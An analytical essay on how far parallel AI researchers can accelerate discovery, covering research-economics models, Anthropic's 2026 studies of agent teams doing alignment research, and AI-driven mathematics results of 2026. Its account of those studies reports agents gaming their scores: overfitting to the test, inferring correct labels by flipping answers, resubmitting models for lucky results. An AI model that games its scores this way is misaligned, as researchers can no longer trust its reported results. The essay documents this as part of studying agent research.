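Automating research would give a company many more researchers, as well as faster ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if AI of expert ability cost no more to run than today's systems. The leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate is based on OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens a day and the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI agents use on a task that would take a person a working day. It could be too high or too low by about a factor of ten.

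This estimate counts days of research per calendar day, so the same computing power could in principle run 20 million AI researchers at human speed or 400,000 at 50 times human speed. Which would finish a theory sooner depends on how much progress each additional researcher adds.

### The equation economists use

Most economic models of research start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

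(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ.

A is the level of technology, for example how little computation a chess program needs to play at a given standard. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each time A doubles, the growth rate from a given research input falls by a factor of 2^β. λ measures how much additional researchers contribute at any one moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by less if λ is below 1, for instance because some researchers duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

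With λ = 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast, so each of them contributes on average a tenth as much as before. If staff numbers are otherwise constant, n times as many researchers reach any given level of technology n^λ times sooner. A theory that would have taken 25 years then takes this long:

| Researchers | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
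| 100 times as many | 7.9 years | 2.5 years | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 times as many | 2.5 years | 3 months | 9 days |
| 1 million times as many | 9.5 months | 9 days | 7 hours |

The bottom row looks wrong for any theory with a long chain of dependent steps. If a theory takes ten steps, each lasting a week and depending on the one before, nobody can finish it in nine days by hiring more researchers.

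At λ = 0.5, a field would need 10,000 times as many researchers to match the progress its existing researchers would make if they worked 100 times faster and never had to wait. By the same reasoning, the 400,000 fast researchers would make about seven times as much progress as the 20 million slow ones.

### Estimates of λ

Nobody knows λ precisely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) pooled published estimates because they varied too much to show how large the effect was. Erdil and colleagues describe the pooled result as fairly strong diminishing returns.

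Only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from steady growth. Suppose the number of researchers in a field grows by 4% a year and its technology improves by 5% a year. The growth rate stays constant only if the gain from additional researchers offsets the increasing difficulty of ideas, which requires λ/β = 5/4. But λ = 0.5 with β = 0.4 fits these figures just as well as λ = 1 with β = 0.8. A sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would make progress ten times as fast in the first case and 100 times as fast in the second. To tell the two apart, economists need periods when research input changed sharply, and they need to know what to count as input. For chess programs, the input could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first group may grow far faster than the second. Erdil and colleagues find that often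 no measure of input explains the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference.

The estimates for AI research are strange in the opposite direction. Chan and colleagues average figures that Ho and Whitfill derived from three areas of the field, and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Taken literally, this means that 100 times as many researchers would make progress about 630 times as fast. That λ is probably too high because computing for experiments grew rapidly over the same period, so the calculation attributes to researchers some progress that came from the extra computing. Ho and Whitfill also used a rough proxy for research labour, the number of people who had published papers in an area. Their 90% intervals for the ratio λ/β run from 0.7 to 2.1 in one area, 0.4 to 2.7 in another and 1.1 to 3.2 in the third.

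Even a good estimate of λ would be based on slow growth in the number of researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, that number took seven decades to grow a hundredfold in the United States, while an automated workforce might grow that much in months or years. They also warn that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius, which no value of λ can represent.

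### Trammell's ceiling

The equation also implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast whenever λ is above zero, a problem that a better value of λ would not fix. The results are strangest when better AI also means more AI researchers. With Chan and colleagues' figures, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, any number of doublings would fit within about 19 months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the model breaks down here, because some problems must be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast.

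In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), an economist at the research group Epoch AI, describes a hypothetical factory where engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, adding staff can't eliminate the wait.

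He calls such tools parallelization technology. In his model, effective research input is the smaller of raw research effort, R, and a ceiling, P, which is the most effort that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine. In Jones's equation, min(R, P) then replaces I. With λ = 0.5, a field that has 10,000 researchers but can use only 400 at once progresses 20 times as fast as a single researcher would, instead of 100 times. The six-result theory from the beginning has such a ceiling, since a fifth researcher would have had nothing to do. Trammell's ceiling can rise, however, as it did when programmers found ways to add numbers in pairs instead of one after another.

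Trammell distinguishes three cases, depending on how fast the ceiling rises once AI does all the research. If it rises at least as fast as research input, the standard model's conclusions hold. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates without limit but takes longer to do so. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep increasing.

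Despite their weaknesses, the figures from Chan and colleagues can illustrate the difference. Suppose that raw effort doubles whenever AI software doubles in quality, and that the ceiling limits progress from the start. If the ceiling also doubles each time, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. If it rises by 80% each time, reaching that speed takes about three years. If it rises by 65%, each doubling takes as long as the last, so progress never speeds up. If it rises by 40%, each doubling takes about a quarter longer than the last. Small differences in how quickly people and AIs learn to organize research can therefore determine whether there is an explosion, and hardly anyone has tried to measure how quickly they learn.

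Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion. He thinks parallelization technology has usually improved fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important limit. But he objects to predicting the date of an explosion from that history, in which no field had millions of researchers to organize.

### Experiments and coordination

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research itself has a ceiling. First, experiments have serial depth, because a training run consists of computations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at the same time, but shortening each run takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Second, a company can't avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible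 versions. Storing them all would require a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

The other reason is that researchers have to coordinate their thinking. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things worth doing, learn from one another's results and combine them. This limit matters more for pen-and-paper theory because it doesn't have to wait for training runs. If progress depends on finding the right definition, most of a million theorists will either duplicate one another's attempts to find it or prove theorems about definitions that turn out to be wrong.

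### A hundred Einsteins

Duplication is especially likely if the researchers are copies of a single model. Trammell remarks that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics sooner than a hundred Einsteins, who would all have had the same biases. A hundred copies of Einstein in 1912 would presumably all have been convinced that space had to be flat around a weak source of gravity.

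If a hundred copies each judge how promising an approach is, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, their average judgement is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. A million copies would do no better. More copies help if their mistakes are random, but if the mistakes come from something the model learned in training, a second model with different training may help more than any number of additional copies.

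Copies also have some large advantages over human teams. They can start with the same knowledge and context, and they can pass on code, experiment logs and results without years of education. This would remove most of the training that delayed Brooks's software projects. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once, when machines take over from people. He also points out that AI researchers will presumably not leave to start rival companies. The alignment researchers Soares describes tended to start their own programmes instead of combining their efforts, and copies willing to work on someone else's approach might avoid that problem.

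The shared biases may not be permanent either. Neural networks are much easier to change than brains, so Trammell expects developers will eventually train AI teams that are more diverse than human ones. But developers would have to choose kinds of diversity that matter to the problem, which may be hard if nobody knows which assumption is holding the theory back.

### Nine agents against two people

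Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which teams of AI agents did alignment research. The first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April), gave the agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A small language model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model has to learn the task from those labels. The score, called the share of the performance gap recovered, is 0 if the larger model does no better than the small one and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct labels.

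Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task that involved predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task, each in its own computing environment, sharing code and posting findings to a common forum. They reached 0.97 within five days and 800 agent-hours. The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

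The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They could invent new methods, whereas the two people were tuning existing ones, and they worked more than twice as many hours as two people could in a week without sleep. They could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so their score partly reflects fitting to the test. Still, several of the agents' methods came from directions the researchers had expected to fail. In one unusual method, the agent examined the larger model's internal representation of each example and kept the examples whose labels fitted it best.

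The results transferred unevenly. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the half-point improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They had tried only one simple way of getting judgements from the model, and suspect that those judgements were not good enough.

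The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often the right one, which let it ignore the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score.

Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Whether they could depends on the longest chain of experiments that must run in sequence, which the study did not measure. A single training run took up to two hours, and the agents built on one another's findings. If the best method needed ten two-hour runs in sequence, finding it would have taken at least about 20 hours, however many agents were working. So 800 agents could not have done the same work in an hour,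 though they might well have done it in less than five days.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August), covers a wider range of problems. It tested whether agents could train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They started from a survey of the literature, and each repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and shared the score with the others. The score combined three to five public tests and measured how much the method closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities did not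 count.

Chen and colleagues report that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting loopholes in a task. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150.

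The comparison is unfair to the people, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because they never saw how their ideas performed and could not improve them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods had been equally good, the best score would still have been about 2.6 standard deviations better than average by chance.

Other tests suggest that much of the improvement was real. The top-scoring method for each behaviour also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But the trained models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by around 10 points in five of them, and the check on general abilities was too insensitive to reject them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to try to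 get a higher score by luck.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best one raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released model scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

### Changing the number of agents or where they start

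Neither study ran the same task with, say, five, 50 and 500 agents, so neither estimates λ. *AgentRxiv* (2025) comes closer. It compares one AI laboratory with three that worked in parallel and could read one another's papers. The three reached high accuracy sooner but cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory. They achieved less per dollar, partly because they sometimes tested similar ideas before learning of one another's results.

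Sharing results seems to help. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where the five agents could see one another's work in the flattery task, the share of the gap closed after 150 attempts fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But they tried each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version had varied by more than this 6.2-point difference.

The two Anthropic studies got different results on whether it helps to start agents on different ideas. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents on one team a different broad research direction, and gave another team no directions. The first team improved much faster and finished with a higher score, while the second soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the model train on its own answers. In the August study, Chen and colleagues gave some teams five different human ideas, one per agent, gave others a single idea to share, and let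 the rest choose for themselves. They ran seven teams of each kind on the problem of disguised harmful requests. The teams with different ideas did no better than the others, and the teams given no human ideas finished slightly ahead, though by too little to rule out chance.

The agents in teams that started with five different ideas soon converged on similar methods. At first, the variety in those teams was equivalent to using nearly four types of method equally often, compared with nearly three in teams that shared one idea. That difference was gone after about 20 attempts, and by the second half all the teams were using the equivalent of little more than one type. Agents in this study were free to abandon their starting idea, so they may have converged because one type of method really was best. Variety might help more on a problem with many promising approaches. The August result is based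 on more teams than the April comparison, which had only one team for each condition, so luck could explain a good deal of the April result.

Researchers can push agents towards less obvious ideas. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues let an agent test a method only if another AI judged it surprising enough. The winning methods were much more novel than before and scored at least as well. In separate simulated conversations, the novel method was much better at preventing the model from seeking power, but worse at preventing flattery.

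Searching for longer brought diminishing returns. Across the ten main runs, teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Chen and colleagues also had two twelve-agent teams work on larger models for a week. One team found its best result 80 hours before the end, and its next 112 submissions did not improve on it. The other team's score rose from 17.1 on the first day to 21.6 on the last. A search that keeps the best of many attempts usually slows down like this. If the quality of the attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2. Agents that learn from earlier attempts can do better than random draws but are also more likely to stop exploring.

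Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described an even larger search. Over two weeks, two kinds of AI agent made about 10,000 attempts to train a small language model in fewer steps. They lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents beat the human record in every session, but people had already made the easier improvements.

Trammell proposes giving the same kind of task to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed period to see at what group size additional agents stop helping. Researchers would then repeat the test with better coordination tools to see whether that size changes. Holding the period fixed would separate the effect of crowding from the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Researchers could also take improvements people have already made and check which ones work without the others. Those could have been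 found at the same time, while improvements that only work on top of earlier ones probably had to come in sequence.

### Searching for a score and searching for a definition

In both Anthropic studies, an agent could test an idea within a couple of hours. That makes it easy to use many agents at once, because a team can compare two methods by their scores without anyone understanding both. The Polymath participants who lowered the bound on prime gaps had the same advantage. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI copies can speed up this kind of search, though nobody has measured by how much.

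These results are much weaker evidence about foundational insight, because people had already decided what to measure. In 1821, a team competing to prove the most theorems about continuous functions would have counted Cauchy's false theorem as a success. The agents could also draw on a large literature. In the flattery task, 98% of their methods used an approach that human researchers had published in 2023.

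Theorists could try to invent a score, but a large search is good at finding a score's weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues had a team improve a model's resistance to hidden instructions on just one test, the model closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same problem, it closed 2% of the gap on one and fell back by 12% on the other. The researchers could discover this because they had those other tests. A theorist with a single imperfect measure of what makes a good definition of agency would have no other test to reveal the problem, and a thousand agents would find more ways to exploit the measure than ten agents would.

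Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They also expect some alignment failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days, so each attempt at a solution would take much longer than 30 minutes. More agents could test more solutions at once, but the team would complete far fewer rounds of testing in the same time.

Progress on the scored problems may indirectly help with the others. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to learning from weak supervision would let people train AI on work that nobody can score directly, which might eventually include theory. For now, they think the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. For most of the failures in the August study, researchers could use existing tests from the literature. But to write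 a test that an AI could pass only with the right concept of an agent, they might first need much of the insight they hoped the AI would supply.

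## What AI did to the pace of mathematics in 2026

Pure mathematics should show what fast AI researchers can do when little holds them up. It needs hardly any experiments, and a computer can check its proofs, whereas nobody can score a definition of agency. The proofs have to be written in Lean, a programming language whose small core program tests every step against fixed logical rules. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, begins in May 2026, when an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem of Paul Erdős about points in the plane. Exactly six months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

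Like Einstein's eight years, the time these proofs took is an upper bound on depth, but AI was doing the work for much of that time.

### From 41.6% to 67.2%

The zeros of the zeta function determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all of them, apart from a simple known set, lie on one vertical line called the critical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the remaining zeros do. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

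Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis itself. In a first session Claude tried about 650 ideas, and none worked. In a second session one instance of Claude acted as coordinator and launched other instances as sub-agents. Each sub-agent received a written brief and a list of files to read, and could not see the conversation with Sumner or the other agents. When a sub-agent claimed a theorem, the coordinator sent it to referees, which were further instances of Claude told to find the error and not to read one another's reports. Claude later described this second session from its logs in Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*.

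The coordinator launched 60 sub-agents, though Sumner interrupted two before they started. Thirty were failed or unused attempts on the hypothesis. Thirteen checked other agents' work, six produced material for the paper that the proof did not need, and nine worked on side results, the literature or the write-up. Only two contributed the core ideas.

### Sub-agent E2

The successful line of work began with a sub-agent's failed attempt to construct an object that would have made the hypothesis automatic. The sub-agent found dozens to hundreds of negative eigenvalues where the construction allowed none. The coordinator reported this to Sumner, then did nothing with the result for twelve hours. It thought of a use for the result when Sumner asked for more ideas.

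The plan relied on an expression due to André Weil, which mathematicians can calculate from either the zeros or the primes. For a finite set of test functions, this expression becomes a matrix with some positive and some negative eigenvalues. A zero on the critical line should contribute one positive eigenvalue. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair should contribute one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Using the primes to limit the number of negative eigenvalues would therefore also limit the number of zeros off the line.

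A sub-agent called E2 began work on this plan at 21:29 UTC on 3 August. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) gives a timestamped record of its work, without its private reasoning. E2 spent seven minutes reading earlier agents' files and then wrote nothing for 32 minutes. By 22:18 it had proved a corrected version of the coordinator's guess about pairs and concluded that the plan was useless. Once E2 had defined the matrix properly, it found no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute, so there was nothing to measure.

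E2 kept working with the matrix. At 22:31 it wrote a test script with an extra column for the share of eigenvalues it could prove positive from only two numbers. E2 could calculate both numbers from the primes: the sum of the eigenvalues, T, and the sum of their squares, S. If T is positive, at least T²/S eigenvalues must be positive. At 23:48, after about 37 minutes with almost no output, E2 wrote out an argument that counted positive eigenvalues instead of negative ones.

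Let f be the share of zeros on the critical line. Each of these contributes at most one positive eigenvalue. The remaining 1 − f come in pairs, so they contribute at most one positive eigenvalue for every two zeros. The number of positive eigenvalues per zero is therefore at most

f + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f)/2.

The calculation from the primes shows that, far enough up the line, there are at least 3/4 per zero. Hence (1 + f)/2 ≥ 3/4, so f is at least 1/2.

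E2 spent the remaining 75 minutes testing this and writing it up. Direct calculations gave 0.766, 0.762 and 0.757, reasonably close to the predicted limit of 0.750. E2 put "Too strong to be new" at the top of its list of reasons for doubt. It delivered its report at 01:03, three hours and 34 minutes after starting. The coordinator also expected the result to be wrong, but the referees found only one gap, which they repaired.

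The next morning Sumner asked for two thirds. A second sub-agent worked for three hours on reducing what the pairs could contribute, including 91 minutes of silence. A technical fault stopped it while it was writing its proof. The coordinator checked the unfinished text line by line and restarted the agent, which reached two thirds in another eleven minutes. A better choice of test functions raised the figure to 67.2%.

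The final draft was ready about 38 hours after Sumner's first message. The two core runs took less than seven hours in total, and the second could not have started until the first finished. The rest of the time went to failed attempts, checking, writing and waiting. Nobody used the clue about negative eigenvalues for twelve hours, a small version of the fourteen years Dedekind kept his definition of the real numbers to himself. Having many agents helped at the start, when nobody could tell which attempt would fail in a useful way, and again when referees could work at the same time. Nothing suggests that more agents would have led E2 to the idea of counting positive eigenvalues any sooner.

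Sumner mostly sent encouragement. Three of the early directions came from Sumner's suggestions, and all three failed. But Sumner's requests to try everything at once, find new ideas and aim for two thirds came just before the launches that mattered.

The proof also needed only a few more steps, which Claude added in a day and a half, because mathematicians had built most of the argument over half a century. Claude writes in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* that its argument removes the assumption of the Riemann hypothesis from a deduction Hugh Montgomery made in 1973. Other mathematicians had recently freed Montgomery's techniques from that assumption, and Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

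### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, in prose and in Lean, that such a breakdown can happen (*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*).

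Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 agents running on a model that was not available to the public. Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that the search took 88 hours and formal verification took another 17. If all the agents worked throughout the search, it took 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

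A single agent might have needed less than a hundred years. In August only one sub-agent in thirty had contributed a core idea, and the share may have been much smaller among 10,000. To find out how much the extra agents helped, OpenAI would have to run the same model on the same problem with a hundred agents and with one. Once the agents started, the steps that had to come in sequence fitted into 88 hours, less than four days.

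The start of the search is also a rather arbitrary place to start counting. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the model's training to 28 August, eleven days before the announcement. The search and verification took about four and a half of those days. More agents could not have shortened the training, which had to reach a certain point before any agent could work at that level.

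Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were also getting close with far fewer resources. They had been working on a rival proof with Claude, and on 20 November they announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports an allegation by researchers at NYU and Anthropic that OpenAI used leaked details of their research. If OpenAI learned something about the route from the leak, the 88 hours exclude steps that others had already taken. If it did not, two mathematicians working with Claude were independently close to what OpenAI used 10,000 agents to find. In either case, the evidence that the proof needed so many agents is weak.

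### The October release

Four weeks later OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes them to an internal model and links to the Navier–Stokes announcement for a description of that model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) and Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) both count 372 results that solve an open problem or make substantial progress on one. That figure is better attested than Williams's count of 706 significant results, which may include several results on the same problem.

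OpenAI's method was quite different from the one it used in September. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Any division of the work was between problems, with hundreds of agents each following its own chain. In terms of the six-result theory, this is like having several hundred separate theories with one worker each, which is the easiest kind of work to divide. It also means that most of these chains were short enough for one agent to complete alone.

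The manuscripts that Aaronson links to are dated from 23 September to 5 October. One of the earliest is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to certain problems. The conjecture implies that one standard method is already about as good as possible for many tasks. The proof is dated only 26 days after OpenAI began training the model. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found that this one introduces a strange recursive code unlike those specialists had been using. The release also proves the conjecture's main applications directly, without relying on the conjecture.

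Other problems solved in the release had been open even longer. The model found a way to multiply n-digit whole numbers in slightly fewer than n log n steps, breaking a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. It also proved that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had settled the same question for whole numbers in the 1970s. How long a problem has been open seems to be a poor measure of its depth.

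The release shows less about how often the method works, because OpenAI published successes, which don't show how many problems the agents tried. Publication also doesn't guarantee that a proof is right. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retraction, but none with a Lean proof had.

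The mathematicians at OpenAI chose the problems and decided what to publish. Thousands of people before them had stated the problems precisely enough to use in a prompt. The prompt for the Unique Games Conjecture could rely on Khot's definition and two decades of attempts that showed why the conjecture mattered.

### From a determinant to the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge started from one of the less prominent arguments in the October release. In the late 1960s Sergei Stepanov had found a new way to prove the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. To limit the number N of points on a curve, Stepanov constructed a function that vanishes m times over at each point. If the function has at most d zeros, counted with repetition, then mN ≤ d, so for a given d, a larger m gives a stronger limit on N.

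For the original hypothesis, about ordinary whole numbers, nobody knew what vanishing several times should mean. Alpöge saw that OpenAI's argument amounted to Stepanov's method with m = 1. Another method already gave a stronger result than OpenAI's, so a search that ranked arguments by the strength of their results would have set OpenAI's argument aside.

Alpöge had Claude compile a rough timeline of what followed, and warned that he might have to correct his own descriptions of the parts Claude understood better than he did. The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The right-hand column below follows Alpöge's explanation of how one idea led to another and is less certain than the dates.

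| Date | Step | What it built on |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | OpenAI publishes the argument, which uses a determinant | Stepanov's method |
| From 6 October | Another determinant shows that a certain quantity is never negative, again with m = 1 | The first determinant |
| 9 October | Numbers from the theory of elliptic curves prove divisible by high powers of a prime, a possible substitute for repeated vanishing | Older theory of these curves |
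| From 19 October | A new and much simpler proof of the finite version uses only the sign of one quantity | Ideas from earlier human proofs, with a link to the same kind of elliptic curve |
| 20 October | Alpöge settles on a weighted count of prime powers as the quantity to control | Experience with a different count |
| Undated | A new kind of determinant reaches m = 2 for whole numbers | The determinants and the sign argument |
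| Undated | Repeating an operation called a theta lift raises m further, and Claude proposes about √X repetitions for primes up to X | The case m = 2 |
| 16 November | The generalized Riemann hypothesis | All the main steps above |

A theta lift turns functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions, which determine how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

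Two people could have worked out the determinants and the sign argument at the same time. After that, reaching m = 2, raising m further and completing the proof had to happen in order. At this level of detail, the longest chain has only four or five steps, although each contains many smaller ones. The whole sequence took 41 days, 27 of them after the choice of 20 October.

Alpöge contributed to the mathematics himself. He had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He recognized the value of OpenAI's argument, looked for the new determinant by analogy with the finite case, and steered Claude towards the right setting. Claude then worked much faster than he could, in areas where he had little expertise. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts this result with the year's other AI results because it seems to have needed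 the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

Some of the 41 days were therefore human time. Alpöge recalled all-nighters and a physical toll, which suggests that Claude often had to wait for him or that he had to work hard to keep up. If his thinking took up half of the 41 days, the work would still have taken about three weeks with an infinitely fast Claude.

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If Alpöge and Claude wrote all of it between 6 October and 20 November, they averaged almost 390,000 lines a day. Many agents can do this kind of writing in parallel, filling in details once they know what each lemma has to state.

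The day after the announcement, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files that found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, and that version passed the same kinds of check. They had removed more than 99% of the text in less than a week. The length of the first version was therefore a very poor guide to how much reasoning the theorem needs, let alone how much of that reasoning must be sequential.

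### Masullo's manuscript

On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on another proof. Masullo had written it without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Although the manuscript was a draft, some people concluded that a human had got there first. Mowshowitz notes that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript of about 940 pages is far from ready and has a number of problems. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November, according to Williams.

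If the gaps can be filled, one person will have found a separate route to the hypothesis at human speed, and AI will have brought the theorem forward by perhaps a year or two. If they can't, the manuscript will be another of many failed attempts at the problem. It is too early to use the manuscript as evidence for either view of how much time AI saved. It also doesn't show how long Alpöge's route would have taken without AI, because Masullo's route is different.

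### Two laboratories, one theorem

On 23 November, three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI published its own later the same day. Leslie Valiant had proposed this in the late 1970s as an algebraic counterpart to the P versus NP problem. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same products of entries, but the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. Computers can calculate determinants quickly, but Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate permanents grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

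Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two proofs. For a table with n rows, Anthropic showed that the size of the circuit grows at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. OpenAI's exponent was 5/4. Since nᵏ equals exp(k log n), any exponent above 1 is enough to outgrow every fixed power of n. The two methods look alike to Aaronson because each shortens a calculation in an intricate way and then finishes with diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique. Neither uses geometric complexity theory, the long programme Ketan Mulmuley developed to attack this question, just as the last of the Weil conjectures was proved without Grothendieck's plan for it.

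This example fits Ogburn and Thomas's argument. It suggests that the prerequisites were in place and that AI systems of a certain ability could find the same route from them. But publication on the same day doesn't show that the discoveries were made on the same day. OpenAI may have had its proof ready and released it when it saw Anthropic's, or it may have known in advance that Anthropic was close. The two models had also learned from much of the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people trained in different schools.

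The same day, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had wanted such an algorithm for decades, and Moshkovitz had spent about two years looking for one. The three attributed the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, a released model. Their own work came after the discovery, when they checked the argument and made it simpler and clearer.

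### The forecasts

Hardly anyone expected this pace. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they expected one in 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their forecasts often, so the group's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, but nowhere near 2026. Williams reports that Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

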